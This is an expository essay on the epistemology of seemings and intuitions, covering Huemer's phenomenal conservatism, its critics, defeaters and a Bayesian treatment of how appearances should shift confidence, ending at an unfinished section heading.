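# When Something Seems True: Strong Intuitions as Evidence and When to Give Them Up

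## What does it mean for something to seem true?

Some claims seem true to people before anyone has argued for them. The Earth seems to be at rest, because a person standing in a field feels no motion and sees the ground stay where it is. Suffering seems bad, and to many people it seems objectively bad, meaning that it would still be bad if everyone approved of it. The Earth actually spins and travels around the Sun, so the appearance of rest misled most people who relied on it. Philosophers still dispute whether anything is objectively bad. Both cases raise the question of how far a claim's seeming true counts as evidence that it is true, and when a person should stop relying on that impression.

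In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, a *seeming* or *appearance* is a mental state in which something strikes a person as being so. The philosopher Michael Huemer sorts seemings by source in *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his 2005 book *Ethical Intuitionism*. Through perception, one line may seem longer than another, and through memory, a person may seem to recall reading something. Through introspection, the awareness of one's own present states of mind, a person may seem to have a headache. Other seemings are intellectual, which means they come from thinking about a claim. For example, it seems that a single straight line can join any two points, though nobody has looked at every pair.

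An *intuition*, in Huemer's sense, is an intellectual seeming that comes before reasoning. Someone has the intuition that p when p seems true to them as a result of thinking about p, not of perceiving, remembering or introspecting, and when this does not depend on inferring p from other beliefs. One example is "It is unjust to punish a person for a crime he did not commit". "The United States should not have gone to war in Iraq in 2003" is not an intuition, even for people who find it obvious, because their impression depends on beliefs about deaths and weapons. Huemer lists "Enjoyment is better than suffering" as an intuition, so the impression that suffering is bad counts as one too, whereas the impression that the Earth is still is mostly perceptual.

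Everyday speech uses the word "intuition" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) mentions experienced nurses who sense at once that a newborn has sepsis, and psychologists call this intuition too. Philipp Berghofer, in *Intuitional Learning* (2021), points out that the word also covers gut feelings and strong convictions, sometimes within a single subject. A beginner in mathematics who has merely learned that (−1) · (−1) = 1 may be quite sure of it without its seeming true in the relevant sense.

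### Seeming without believing

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length, one ending in arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outwards. The line with the fins looks longer. A sensible person who measures both lines with a ruler stops believing that they differ, but they still look unequal. The lines therefore seem to differ to someone who doesn't believe that they do, so seeming and believing can't be the same thing. Huemer adds that measuring also relies on appearances. Each line *seems*, next to the ruler, to be two inches long, and the viewer trusts that appearance more than the earlier one.

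Intuitions can persist in the same way. For any condition, such as being a teacup or being a prime number, it seems obvious that there is a set containing exactly the things that meet it. Even an impossible condition determines a set, the empty one. Logicians call the principle that every condition determines a set *naive comprehension*. Around 1901 Bertrand Russell found that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* gives the full argument, which has three steps.

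1. Consider the condition of not being a member of oneself. The set of teacups meets it, because a set of teacups is not a teacup. By the principle, there is a set R that contains all the things that are not members of themselves, and nothing else.
2. Suppose that R is a member of itself. Nothing in R is a member of itself, so R is not a member of itself.
3. Suppose instead that R is not a member of itself. Then R meets the condition, and R contains everything that meets the condition, so R is a member of itself.

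In symbols, if R = {x : x ∉ x}, then R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R. This is a contradiction, so there is no such set, and the principle that implies there is one is false. The logician Gottlob Frege had built a foundation for arithmetic on a law that implies this principle. Russell wrote to him about the contradiction in June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's work was already in press, and Frege conceded in his reply that the law was false.

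The principle still looks true. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), Huemer uses it as a standard case of a claim that appears correct to people who know that it is not. He also notes that Russell's argument against it relied on other intuitions, including the intuition that nothing that entails a contradiction is true. Examining the principle more closely would not have exposed the error.

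Belief also occurs without a seeming. The philosopher George Bealer, whom Hunt quotes, believes many mathematical theorems because of their proofs, although they seem neither true nor false to him. McAllister's *Seemings as Sui Generis* (2018) gives a stronger case, in which a belief conflicts with how things seem. When a car accelerates from rest, a helium balloon hung in the middle of it moves forward, because the denser air shifts to the rear and displaces it. To most people it seems that the balloon will swing back. A person can learn the physics and believe the result, and it can still seem wrong to them.

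Some philosophers have nevertheless identified intuitions with beliefs; David Lewis called them "simply opinions". A defender might reply that the person looking at the Müller-Lyer lines holds two beliefs at once, that the lines differ and that they do not. McAllister answers that everyone who knowingly looks at the illusion would then be irrational, which is hard to accept. Farley, in *Seemings and Moore's Paradox*, offers evidence from ordinary language. It is sensible to say of a stick standing in water, "The stick is straight, but it does not seem straight to me", but absurd to say, "The stick is straight, but I do not believe that it is". Few people now defend the view, and the illusions are enough reason to reject it.

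### Is a seeming an inclination to believe?

A natural fallback is to say that a seeming is a disposition or inclination to believe something, which a person may resist. Tucker, in *Seemings and Justification*, grants that this view has an advantage, since everyone already understands what an inclination to believe is. It also fits many illusions, where someone who knows that two lines are equal may still feel tempted to call them unequal.

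But people are inclined to believe things for all sorts of reasons. McAllister imagines a Kansas City Chiefs fan who wants a Super Bowl win so badly that they are inclined to expect one, even while it seems to them that the team will lose. Ernest Sosa's version of the view excludes the fan, at least where intuitions are concerned, because it defines an intuition as a disposition to believe a claim merely on the basis of understanding it, and the fan's inclination comes from hope. Bealer objects that a person can have a disposition while it is inactive. Someone driving home in heavy traffic may be disposed the whole way to accept naive comprehension, though nothing about sets seems true to them at the time. To meet the objection, the inclination would have to be conscious, a felt pull towards belief.

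Huemer thinks that even the felt pull toward belief can vanish while the seeming stays, as when someone has grown so used to an illusion that they no longer feel tempted to believe it. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux reply that the pull is still there but a stronger one outweighs it, much as a dieter wants cake but declines it. McAllister objects that the dieter feels a struggle, while a person looking at a familiar illusion feels none. This seems hard to settle because the evidence is what people find when they look inward, and they report different things. Timothy Williamson, for example, reports that when he considers a well-known counterexample to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, he finds only a conscious inclination to believe.

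A better argument against the inclination view is that how things seem can explain what we are inclined to believe. When people are asked why they are inclined to think there is a cat on the couch, they answer that it looks that way. This answer is informative, which it would not be if the look and the inclination were the same thing. A defender of the inclination view could reply that, in the case of intuition, understanding the claim explains the inclination to believe it. Berghofer's example counts against that reply. Someone may fully understand the statement that 2 is the only even prime number without yet seeing that it is true, then find it obvious after recalling that 2 divides every even number. Their understanding of the statement did not change, so something else did. A sceptic can still call the change a very quick inference, so the argument weakens the inclination view without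 refuting it.

### A distinct kind of experience

Most philosophers who think that seemings can justify beliefs hold that a seeming is a distinct kind of experience, with a claim as its content and a characteristic feel. William Tolhurst called this feel "felt veridicality", the feel of a state that reveals how things are. Tucker, who accepts the view, concedes that when critics press its supporters to explain this feel, they soon fall back on examples and metaphors, such as saying that the seeming "recommends" its content or "assures" the person of it. Byerly argues that the main reasons for thinking such a state exists are insufficient.

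Earl Conee and Michael Tooley have explored the idea that its seeming that p may just be a belief, or an inclination to believe, that one has evidence for p. The balloon example is a problem for this proposal too, since a person can recognise excellent evidence that the balloon will go forward while it still seems that it won't. A carpenter running a hand along a board can also find that the wood seems rough without thinking about evidence.

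It matters whether a seeming is a belief, an urge to believe, or an experience, because a belief cannot support itself and a bare urge to believe something looks like poor evidence for it. An experience is a more promising source of support. But this calls for some caution, because philosophers who want seemings to justify beliefs have a motive to prefer the view that seemings are experiences.

### Do intuition and perception have anything in common?

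Michael DePaul doubts that the states we call seemings have anything interesting in common, because seeing a squirrel, remembering a meal, noticing that one is thirsty and grasping a truth of arithmetic are extremely different. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* replies by comparing three beliefs. Jon believes that x + y = y + x for all numbers because it is intuitively obvious. Mary believes that the cat is on the couch because she seems to see it there. Sally believes that a court wrongly convicted her son because she cannot bear to think otherwise. Jon and Mary share something that Sally lacks, since each believes something because it simply seems to be the case.

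This makes it reasonable to use one word for the role that these states play in forming beliefs. It does not establish that a single kind of state plays the role each time, and McAllister admits that he assumes this for simplicity. Berghofer, who does think of intuitions as experiences, argues that mathematical ones differ from perceptions in how they present things. Seeing a black book on a desk gives no hint of why it must be there, whereas the intuition that 2 + 3 = 5 seems to show why it could not be otherwise. So the shared name alone gives little reason to infer that moral intuition is mostly reliable because eyesight is, or the reverse.

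### Two kinds of defeater

People sometimes learn things that should make them stop relying on a seeming. Epistemologists call such information a *defeater*, and the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A *rebutting defeater* is evidence that what seemed true is false. For example, a stick half under water looks bent, but it feels straight when someone runs a hand along it. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to stop relying on the seeming that isn't evidence that it is false. Suppose an object looks red, and then someone learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The object's look is no longer a good guide to its colour, but the lamp is no evidence that the object is some other colour, since red things look red in red light too.

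Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, states the distinction more precisely. Let P, "the object looks red", be a reason for believing Q, "the object is red". A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q. An undercutting defeater is a reason for doubting that P would be true only if Q were. The two call for different responses. A person who feels the stick should conclude that it is straight, while a person who hears about the lamp should stop treating the object's look as evidence that it is red and, with nothing else to go on, have no opinion about its colour.

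Defeaters can lose their force in turn. In Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*| 

the example is about swans. Someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that they are not, which is a rebutting defeater. Then Simon, whom everyone trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert might still be right by luck, but his word no longer counts, and the white swans support the original conclusion again.

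Huemer applies the same division to intuitions. Evidence can count directly against the claim that seemed true, or it can suggest that the intuition was unreliable. Russell's contradiction is a rebutting defeater for naive comprehension. The Müller-Lyer illusion can have both kinds of defeater. Measuring the lines with a ruler rebuts the appearance that they differ in length. Someone who hears only that fins distort judgments of length has an undercutting defeater, and should stop trusting the appearance without concluding that the lines are equal. The defeater doesn't have to remove the seeming in any of these cases, and the stick still looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight.

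It helps to separate three questions: whether a seeming gives any support to the claim that seems true, how much support it gives, and what cancels that support. According to Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism, a seeming does give some support, so long as no defeater is present. A person could accept this principle and still think the support negligible. Someone who thinks the apparent badness of suffering is strong evidence can still hold that a good enough explanation of where that appearance comes from would cancel the support.

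## Does the fact that something seems true justify believing it?

Huemer thinks it does, up to a point. He first stated his principle of phenomenal conservatism in *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001), writing that if it seems to someone as if P, that person has "at least prima facie justification for believing that P", meaning justification that stands unless something defeats it. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, he wrote that someone to whom it seems that p has "at least some degree of justification for believing that p" if there are no defeaters.

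Huemer added the phrase "some degree of" in the 2007 wording so that what he calls a "weak and wavering appearance" would not fully justify a belief. Suppose a stranger across a station platform looks faintly like an old schoolfriend. The 2001 wording suggests that a person with no reason for doubt could simply believe it is the friend. Under the 2007 wording, the faint likeness may give only faint support. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, one of Huemer's main critics, separates the claim that a seeming gives *some* justification from the claim that it gives *enough* justification for belief. Most of the objections she has published with John Hawthorne count against the second claim.

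Huemer also widened the principle, which at first covered only beliefs not inferred from other beliefs. Tooley objects to the wider version. Suppose someone makes a fallacious inference without noticing the error, so the conclusion seems true in light of the premises. The premises do not support the conclusion, yet by the 2007 principle the person has some justification for believing it. Huemer can accept this result, since the person could give no reason for rejecting the conclusion, or he can return to the narrower principle. The choice does not affect intuitions, which by definition do not depend on inference.

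Huemer allows that the whole world could be radically different from how it appears. The principle does not imply that seemings are the only source of justification, but Huemer accepts that bolder thesis too. McAllister (2024), in *Seemings and the foundations of justification*, defends a version of it for beliefs that need no support from other beliefs.

Laurence BonJour agrees that intuitions can justify beliefs, but requires that the person first consider the claim with reasonable care. Huemer thinks that even a hasty intuition gives a belief some support. People know that careless judgments tend to go wrong, however, and this knowledge defeats the support. On his view, if they discovered that long thought made their intuitions worse, they should prefer the quick ones.

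### The self-defeat argument

Huemer argues that nobody can reasonably reject phenomenal conservatism, because anyone who rejects it does so based on how things seem to them.

1. Every belief that is a serious candidate for being justified rests on how things seem to the believer. (Wishful thinking and blind faith produce other beliefs, but those are not serious candidates.)
2. A belief is justified only if it rests on something that is a source of justification.
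3. Therefore, if seemings are not a source of justification, no belief is justified, including the belief that seemings are not a source of justification.

The opening premise is a claim about psychology. According to Huemer, a cat on the couch helps cause the belief that a cat is there only by making it appear that one is. Someone in an empty room to whom things appeared exactly the same would believe the same thing. Even sceptics who distrust the senses rely on appearances, because the premises of their argument seem true to them.

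The other premise depends on the difference between having good reasons for a belief and believing for those reasons. Huemer imagines Henry, who understands compelling arguments for evolution but stubbornly refuses to accept them. Then a tarot reader tells him the theory is true, and he believes it. Henry has good reasons for his belief, but it is unjustified because he holds it on the tarot reader's word.

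If the argument works, it shows that nobody can justifiably believe phenomenal conservatism is false. To conclude that the principle is true, Huemer also assumes that something is justified to some extent, which he calls "literally the least we could assume".

The premises don't establish the principle, though. *Huemer's Self-Defeat Argument* (2010), a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, sets out a version of the argument that concludes only that no beliefs are justified unless appearances are *sometimes* a source of justification. BonJour's theory is consistent with this weaker conclusion but not with the principle. He accepts introspection and intuition as direct sources of justification but not the senses, so he can defend his theory by intuition without undermining it.

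Huemer replies that such a theory must identify a feature that some seemings have and others lack, and that this feature must affect what people believe. BonJour points out that intuitive truths appear *necessary*, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. But people believe that 1 + 2 = 3 because it seems true, and someone with no concept of necessity would believe it too. If only the appearance of necessity gave justification, then by the rule that made Henry's belief unjustified, these people's belief would also be unjustified. The feature must also be relevant. A theory could avoid defeating itself by saying that no appearance justifies anything except the appearance that the theory is true, but that exception would be arbitrary.

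Peter Markie's objection, which Huemer reports in his survey of the debate for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies to this reply. A seeming might justify a belief only under certain background conditions, even though the belief need not be based on those conditions. Similarly, striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, though the oxygen is not part of the striking. One background condition might be that the seeming comes from a reliable faculty, whether or not the believer has ever thought about that. The premises of the self-defeat argument don't seem to rule this out. The argument therefore makes a good case that some seemings justify beliefs, but showing that all of them do requires a further argument.

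Conee attacks the claim that justified beliefs rest on seemings. He points out that people often believe the conclusion of an inference even though it does not seem true to them, as when someone has learned the physics of the helium balloon. Huemer replies that such a belief rests on premises, and that the chain of premises ends in things that do seem true. A detective may conclude from DNA found at the crime scene that a suspect is guilty, but that evidence depends on an investigator having seen a hair on the floor. Huemer's reply is reasonable, but if DePaul is right that seemings have nothing interesting in common, showing that intuitions can justify beliefs gives no reason to think that perceptual experiences can.

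In *Phenomenal Conservatism and Self-defeat Arguments*, Moti Mizrahi tries to show that Huemer's self-defeat argument proves too much by building parallel arguments for other theories. One is for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it. Its premises are that all serious candidates for justified belief rest on reliable processes, and that a belief is justified only if it rests on a source of justification. The conclusion is that anyone who denies that reliable processes are such a source has no justified beliefs. Mizrahi builds another for evidentialism, the theory that a belief's justification depends on the quality of the believer's evidence. If every theory has its own self-defeat argument, Huemer's argument gives no reason to prefer his theory.

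Huemer had already replied that evidentialism is compatible with his principle, and that the copies for incompatible theories begin with a false premise. Mizrahi answers that compatible theories can still compete. A dead battery and an empty tank are rival explanations of why a car will not start, though both could be true. To support his charge that the premise is false, Huemer can point out that if people's belief-forming processes became unreliable but appearances stayed the same, they would keep the same beliefs. This suggests that their beliefs are not based on reliability. A reliabilist can reply that the belief is based on the process, and that reliability is a background condition of the kind Markie describes. If that position is coherent, as it appears to be, self-defeat gives no reason to prefer either theory over the other.

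BonJour is willing to say that if Huemer's defence is the best available, the result is scepticism about the beliefs in question. Huemer answers that the reasoning towards scepticism also relies on premises that seem true, so if seeming true doesn't justify belief, that reasoning doesn't justify its conclusion. But a self-defeating argument can still cause trouble, as Silva (2015) argues in *Epistemically Self-defeating Arguments and Skepticism about Intuition* for arguments that intuition is unreliable. If someone trusts intuitions, and their intuitions lead to the conclusion that intuitions are untrustworthy, they can hardly restore that trust by pointing out that the conclusion came from intuitions.

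### Could two beliefs seem equally good and differ in justification?

Huemer also has an argument that does not depend on what beliefs are based on. In *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition* (2006), he asks the reader to imagine Susan, a brain in a vat whose apparent perceptions are all unreliable, though she has no reason to suspect this. She also has reliable clairvoyance. One day she seems to see a dog, and she has a clairvoyant experience of a purple unicorn in a field. There is no dog, but the unicorn is real. The two experiences seem equally clear and trustworthy to her.

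If reliability decides what is justified, Susan should believe in the unicorn and not in the dog. Suppose she does, and describes her state of mind accurately. She would have to say that the two experiences seem alike to her in every way that matters, but that she accepts only one of them, "for no apparent reason". Huemer calls this the Absurd Speech, and he thinks no rational person could be in the state it describes. More generally, if anything besides appearances affected justification, two beliefs could be alike in every apparent respect but only one of them justified, and a person who held only that one could give the same speech. So two beliefs that seem equally good in every relevant way must be equally justified.

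A reliabilist can agree that the speech sounds irrational but deny that this settles the matter. Alvin Goldman, a leading reliabilist, distinguishes a strong sense of justification, which requires reliability, from a weaker sense in which a deceived person's beliefs may be justified. Susan's belief in the dog could then be justified only in the weaker sense. Many philosophers will feel that the weaker sense is the one that matters for deciding what to believe, since Susan can consult only her evidence about how reliable her faculties are, not their actual reliability.

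Even so, the argument isn't enough to establish Huemer's phenomenal conservatism. It requires Susan to treat the dog and the unicorn alike, which she could do by suspending judgment about both. Huemer therefore adds that if appearances determine what people are justified in believing, the most natural thing to count in favour of p is the appearance that p. That is plausible, but it comes close to assuming the point in dispute.

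Memory poses another problem for the idea that justification depends only on how things appear. People know many things without recalling how they learned them, and Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Not So Phenomenal!*, doubt that a seeming accompanies each of these beliefs. Lasonen-Aarnio pressed the point in a published debate with Huemer in 2024. In *Evidence Is Seemings*, which is based on his side of that debate, Huemer replies that people need evidence to acquire a belief but not to keep it. Keeping it requires only that there be no defeaters and that memory work normally. This is a sensible view of memory, but whether someone's memory is working normally does not depend on how things appear to them. Huemer's reply is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that beliefs which appear alike must be equally justified.

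In the same debate, Lasonen-Aarnio raised the problem of people who cannot tell which appearances they have. Huemer suggests that such a person might mistake some other mental state for an appearance. They might then be able to infer that its content is true, because they reasonably think it appeared true to them, but they would lack the direct support that an appearance gives. The same could happen to someone who mistakes a strong wish for an intuition.

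### The walnut tree, the fanatic and the angry face

In Markie's best-known counterexample, someone looks at a walnut tree and it suddenly seems to them that it was planted on 24 April 1914. Nothing on the tree indicates the date, and the impression comes from a brain malfunction. If the person has no reason for doubt, phenomenal conservatism implies that they have some justification for believing in that date. In Tooley's case, it seems to someone that a certain religion is true and that they should kill everyone who rejects it, and they have no other evidence either way. Clayton Littlejohn worries that such a person might then be morally justified in trying to kill them.

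Huemer accepts that a person in either position would have some justification. He adds that real people have defeaters for both beliefs. They know that nobody can tell a tree's planting date by looking at it, and that there are many conflicting religions whose followers mostly believe what they were raised to believe. A person may also need far more justification, and more investigation, before acting on a belief with terrible practical consequences, so having some justification for the belief does not entitle the fanatic to kill.

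Huemer tells people who still find the verdicts wrong that their reactions to such strange cases are unreliable. It is hard even to imagine a tree seeming to have been planted on a particular day, and people may be judging an imaginary fanatic who has no defeaters by what they rightly think of actual fanatics. This warning is fair, but Huemer himself relies on reactions to the case of Susan, with her vat and her unicorn, which is at least as strange as the walnut tree. If strangeness makes reactions weaker evidence, some of the support for phenomenal conservatism is weakened along with the objections to it.

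Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio offer an even odder counterexample, which counts against even the claim that a seeming provides *some* justification. Suppose that it seems to someone that there are no seemings. This cannot raise the probability that there are none, because it is itself a seeming. One could call the seeming its own defeater, but Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio object that if every awkward case counts as defeat, the principle becomes trivial. Perhaps the best response is that anyone who notices having the seeming has ordinary evidence against its content. The problem arises only for claims about seemings themselves, so we can learn little from it about intuitions on other subjects.

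A more realistic worry is that people's beliefs, wishes and fears can change how things look to them, which philosophers call *cognitive penetration*. In an example from Susanna Siegel, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry. Without her knowing it, this belief makes his face look angry to her, though an ordinary observer would see no anger. According to phenomenal conservatism, she now has some justification for believing that Jack is angry, but only because she already believed it without justification. Something similar could happen with intuitions if commitment to a theory makes its principles seem obvious.

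Some of the principle's defenders look for a different fault in Jill. Matthew Skene suggests that Jill is irrational but her belief is rational, and that critics confuse the two. Tucker thinks she has justification but is open to blame and lacks something else that knowledge requires. In *Evidence Is Seemings*, Huemer replies to cases of this general kind with an example. Someone irrationally takes a dog for a black cat and writes in a diary that they petted a black cat that day. Ten years later, having forgotten the event, they read the entry. It is reasonable for them to believe that they petted a black cat because their evidence now supports it, even though an irrational belief produced that evidence.

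The diary example shows that evidence with a bad origin can still support a belief for someone who knows nothing of the origin. But Jill's case may not be like this. People who read their old diaries have independent reasons to think that most of the entries are true. The diarist has also forgotten the mistaken belief, whereas Jill still holds hers and would be using the look of Jack's face to support the belief that made it look that way. It isn't obviously a mistake to think that this leaves her no better justified than before. Both sides can agree, however, that if Jill found out why his face looked angry, she would have an undercutting defeater and should stop relying on how it looked.

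### The demand for evidence of reliability

Jill's case may suggest that people should not rely on seemings until they have checked them. BonJour and Matthias Steup hold that a seeming justifies a belief only if the person also has some reason to think that seemings are a good guide to the truth. Philosophers call this a *metajustification*, because it is a reason to think that another reason is good. BonJour argues that without one, the truth of the belief would be at best an accident from the person's own point of view. Roger White raises a related objection based on probability.

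The demand for a reason to trust seemings may lead to an infinite regress. If someone defends their eyesight by its good record, they then need a reason to think that a good record is a sign of reliability, and another reason to trust that one. It seems arbitrary to demand this of seemings but not of the reasons given to support them, yet if the demand applies to everything, nothing is ever justified. Huemer also observes that BonJour doesn't apply the demand consistently. When critics ask for evidence that intuition is reliable, BonJour answers that they are refusing to take intuition seriously as a basis for belief, but a defender of perception can give the same answer.

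A more modest demand is that we have some reason to think most of what seems true is true. Huemer thinks he can meet it with examples. It seems to him that there is a table in front of him, and there is; it seems to him that 2 + 2 = 4, and it does. This is a weak check, because a brain in a vat could do the same and get the same result. Huemer's better point is that any theory of justification, even the correct one, might be impossible to defend without using it somewhere. The regress is a good reason not to require evidence that each seeming is reliable before we trust it, but it doesn't justify ignoring such evidence once we have it, and we have some for many kinds of intuition.

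Reliabilists handle the hard cases more easily. Seemings like the one about the walnut tree don't reliably indicate when a tree was planted, so the belief about the date is unjustified. Jill's experience gives her no justification because her prior belief would have made Jack look angry whatever his mood. But reliabilists must also accept that a brain in a vat has unjustified beliefs, even though it reasons from its experiences exactly as an ordinary person does. The two theories can be compatible, since a reliabilist who thinks that seemings are usually accurate can say that they justify beliefs for that reason.

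### Is something other than the seeming doing the work?

Conee, Robert Audi and Tooley, all contributors to Tucker's collection, suspect that something behind the seeming justifies the belief. When an apple looks red, the obvious candidate is the visual experience. When it seems true that nothing is both completely red and completely blue, it may be the person's understanding of the claim, which is central to Audi's account of self-evident truths. An advantage of this approach is that it can explain what is wrong with the impression about the walnut tree, which isn't based on any experience or understanding that bears on the date.

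Some philosophers go further and say that the person must be directly aware of a fact. This makes it hard to see how a false intuition could ever justify anything. Naive comprehension seemed true to able logicians before 1901, but there was no such fact for them to be aware of. Huemer also discusses Sam, who feels resentment but mistakes it for indignation. The next day Sam feels real indignation and can't tell the two feelings apart, so it would be odd for him to believe only the second time that he was indignant. But this objection does not apply to the milder view that experience or understanding justifies beliefs, since a person can understand a claim very well and still be wrong about it.

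Williamson, Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch reject the view, shared by Huemer and many of his critics, that philosophers treat intuitions as evidence. In one example, someone glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly concludes that it is noon. Most philosophers say that this person does not know the time, although the belief is true and seems justified. For Williamson, the evidence against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief is that the person does not know, which is a fact about the example, not about a philosopher's state of mind. Cappelen and Deutsch stress the arguments that philosophers give about such examples, for instance that the person is right only by luck.

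Huemer can accept much of this. On his view, the seeming entitles a person to start from the claim that she doesn't know, but he doesn't think anyone uses the seeming itself as a premise. He uses the word "evidence" for whatever gives such an entitlement. The argument from luck also needs a starting point, because someone could ask why luck rules out knowledge, and eventually the answer will be a claim that just seems right. A disagreement remains over false intuitions. If only facts are evidence, Frege's intuition about his law gave him none, however obvious the law seemed. Jackson also argues, in *Against the Phenomenal View of Evidence*, that evidence is harder for two people to share if it consists of private seemings.

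### After a defeater

Huemer holds that a reason for doubting a seeming must itself come from other seemings. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines appear to differ in length, which conflicts with the appearance, on measuring them, that both are two inches long. *The problem of mutual defeat in Strong Phenomenal Conservatism* examines the worry that each appearance defeats the other, so that someone who has measured the lines should have no opinion about whether they are equal. The paper argues that comparing the strength or number of the appearances does not solve the problem. The worry is less pressing for undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that an appearance is reliable. For example, the fact that the lines look unequal is no reason to doubt a report that the fins at their ends distort judgments of length.

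People can agree about a seeming that has an undercutting defeater without settling these disputes. Huemer's principle makes an exception for defeaters, the version of reliabilism he takes from Goldman excludes beliefs whose holders have reason to think their method unreliable, and BonJour allows defeaters for intuition and introspection. Even someone who thinks that only facts are evidence can say that a person who hears about a red lamp isn't justified in relying on the supposed fact that the object is red. So if a person has good reason to think that a claim would seem true whether or not it was, and has no other evidence for it, they should stop treating the seeming as support. The fact that the claim still seems true doesn't help, since they should expect that either way.

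## How much should a seeming change one's confidence?

A seeming that supports a claim might support it strongly or only very slightly. To measure how much, philosophers usually use Bayesian epistemology, which represents a person's confidence in a claim as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). It holds that a rational person's confidence follows the rules of probability, and it treats the fact that a claim seems true as evidence like any other.

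Suppose a psychologist draws puzzles that each show two horizontal lines, one above the other. She tosses a coin for each puzzle, making the upper line slightly longer on heads and the lines equal on tails. A viewer who knows this should start with a confidence of 0.5 that the upper line is longer. Suppose the upper line seems longer to this viewer in 95 per cent of the puzzles where it is longer, but also in 10 per cent of the puzzles where the lines are equal. In 200 puzzles, about 100 of each kind, it should seem longer about 105 times, and in about 95 of those it really will be. So when the upper line seems longer, the viewer's confidence should rise to 95/105, or about 0.90.

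Bayes' rule gives the same figure. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. The viewer starts with odds of 1 to 1 and ends with odds of 9.5 to 1, which is a probability of 9.5/10.5, again about 0.90.

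Under the rule, the vividness of a seeming matters only if vivid seemings are less often wrong, so a faint impression can be better evidence than a vivid one. Suppose that viewers at the back of a large hall rarely get any impression of which line is longer, but 40 in 1,000 have a faint sense that the upper line is longer when it is, and only 2 in 1,000 have it when the lines are equal. The ratio is 20, and a viewer who has the faint impression should be about 95 per cent confident that the upper line is longer. An overwhelming impression that occurs equally often whether or not the line is longer should not change a viewer's confidence.

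The probabilities depend on what the person knows about the situation. In *The Perils of Dogmatism* (2007), Crispin Wright imagines waking to a brightness outside the bedroom window, which could come from a setting full moon or a parked car's headlight. Which of these the brightness supports may depend on what the person knows about the lunar cycle and the position of the room, so the same brightness can be good evidence for the moon on one night and no evidence for it on another.

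A seeming can also have a high likelihood ratio and still leave a claim improbable. In Markie's example, it suddenly seems to someone that a walnut tree was planted on 24 April 1914. If the tree was equally likely to have been planted on any day in a certain century, the odds against that date are about 36,500 to 1. Even if the impression were a thousand times more likely when the date was right than when it was wrong, the person's confidence should stay below 3 per cent. This may explain why critics find it absurd to believe the date, although Huemer says only that the person has *some* justification.

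Probabilities have to be interpreted more loosely for intuitions about logic and mathematics. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0, so a perfect Bayesian would have rejected naive comprehension even before Russell derived a contradiction from it. People who have not yet worked out the logic can still ask how often principles that seem this obvious turn out to be false, and set their confidence accordingly.

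### When the rival predicts the same appearance

The viewer now notices that the upper line has fins that splay outwards and the lower line has arrowheads, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion. The psychologist adds these to every puzzle, whichever way the coin lands. Suppose that, with the fins in place, the upper line seems longer in 95 per cent of the puzzles where the lines are equal and in 95 per cent of those where the upper line is longer. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the viewer's confidence should return to 0.50.

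An appearance is *neutral* between two hypotheses if it is equally probable on both. The feeling that the ground is at rest is neutral between a still Earth and a moving one if people would feel no motion on either. More instances of a neutral appearance don't help decide between the hypotheses. If a hundred other people agree that the upper finned line seems longer, the viewer learns nothing more about its length, because they would probably have agreed whether or not it was longer.

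Explaining the appearance away returned the viewer's confidence to its starting point of 0.50. If the viewer had started at 0.80, perhaps because the psychologist was using a biased coin, their confidence would have returned to 0.80. A good explanation of why something would seem true even if it were false removes the support that the seeming gave, but it doesn't refute the claim. Confidence should drop below its starting point only if the seeming is *more* probable when the rival is true than when the claim is true, or if there is other evidence against the claim.

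Suppose an assistant then measures the lines with a ruler and reports that they are equal. The assistant is sometimes careless, but this report is 20 times more likely if the lines are equal than if the upper one is longer, and the fins have no effect on the ruler. The odds that the upper line is longer fall from 1:1 to 1:20, which lowers the viewer's confidence that it is longer to about 0.05. Without the fins, the appearance would have favored the upper line being longer by 9.5:1, and the report would have lowered the viewer's confidence only to about 0.32. The explanation therefore makes a large difference to the viewer's final confidence, although all the evidence that the lines are equal comes from the ruler.

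Often nobody knows whether an explanation is correct. Suppose the viewer saw the puzzle only for a moment and didn't notice the ends of the lines. A friend suggests that there may have been fins. If the lines are equal, there is a 0.3 chance that the friend is right, in which case the upper line would seem longer with probability 0.95. If there were no fins, the probability is only 0.10, as in the original puzzles. The overall probability of the appearance, if the lines are equal, is

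0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.355

The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.355, or about 2.7, and the viewer's confidence should be about 0.73. The friend's suggestion has lowered it from 0.90, but much of the support for the claim remains. If the chance of fins were 0.6, confidence would fall to about 0.61.

"The lines are equal and have fins" predicts the appearance as well as "the upper line is longer" does, but it started with a probability of only 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, while the claim that the upper line is longer started at 0.5. Anyone can make a rival hypothesis fit an appearance by adding an explanation to it, but the addition makes the rival less probable to begin with. Merely describing how a false claim could have seemed true, without reason to think that explanation probable, isn't enough to take confidence back to 0.50.

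### A table under a red light

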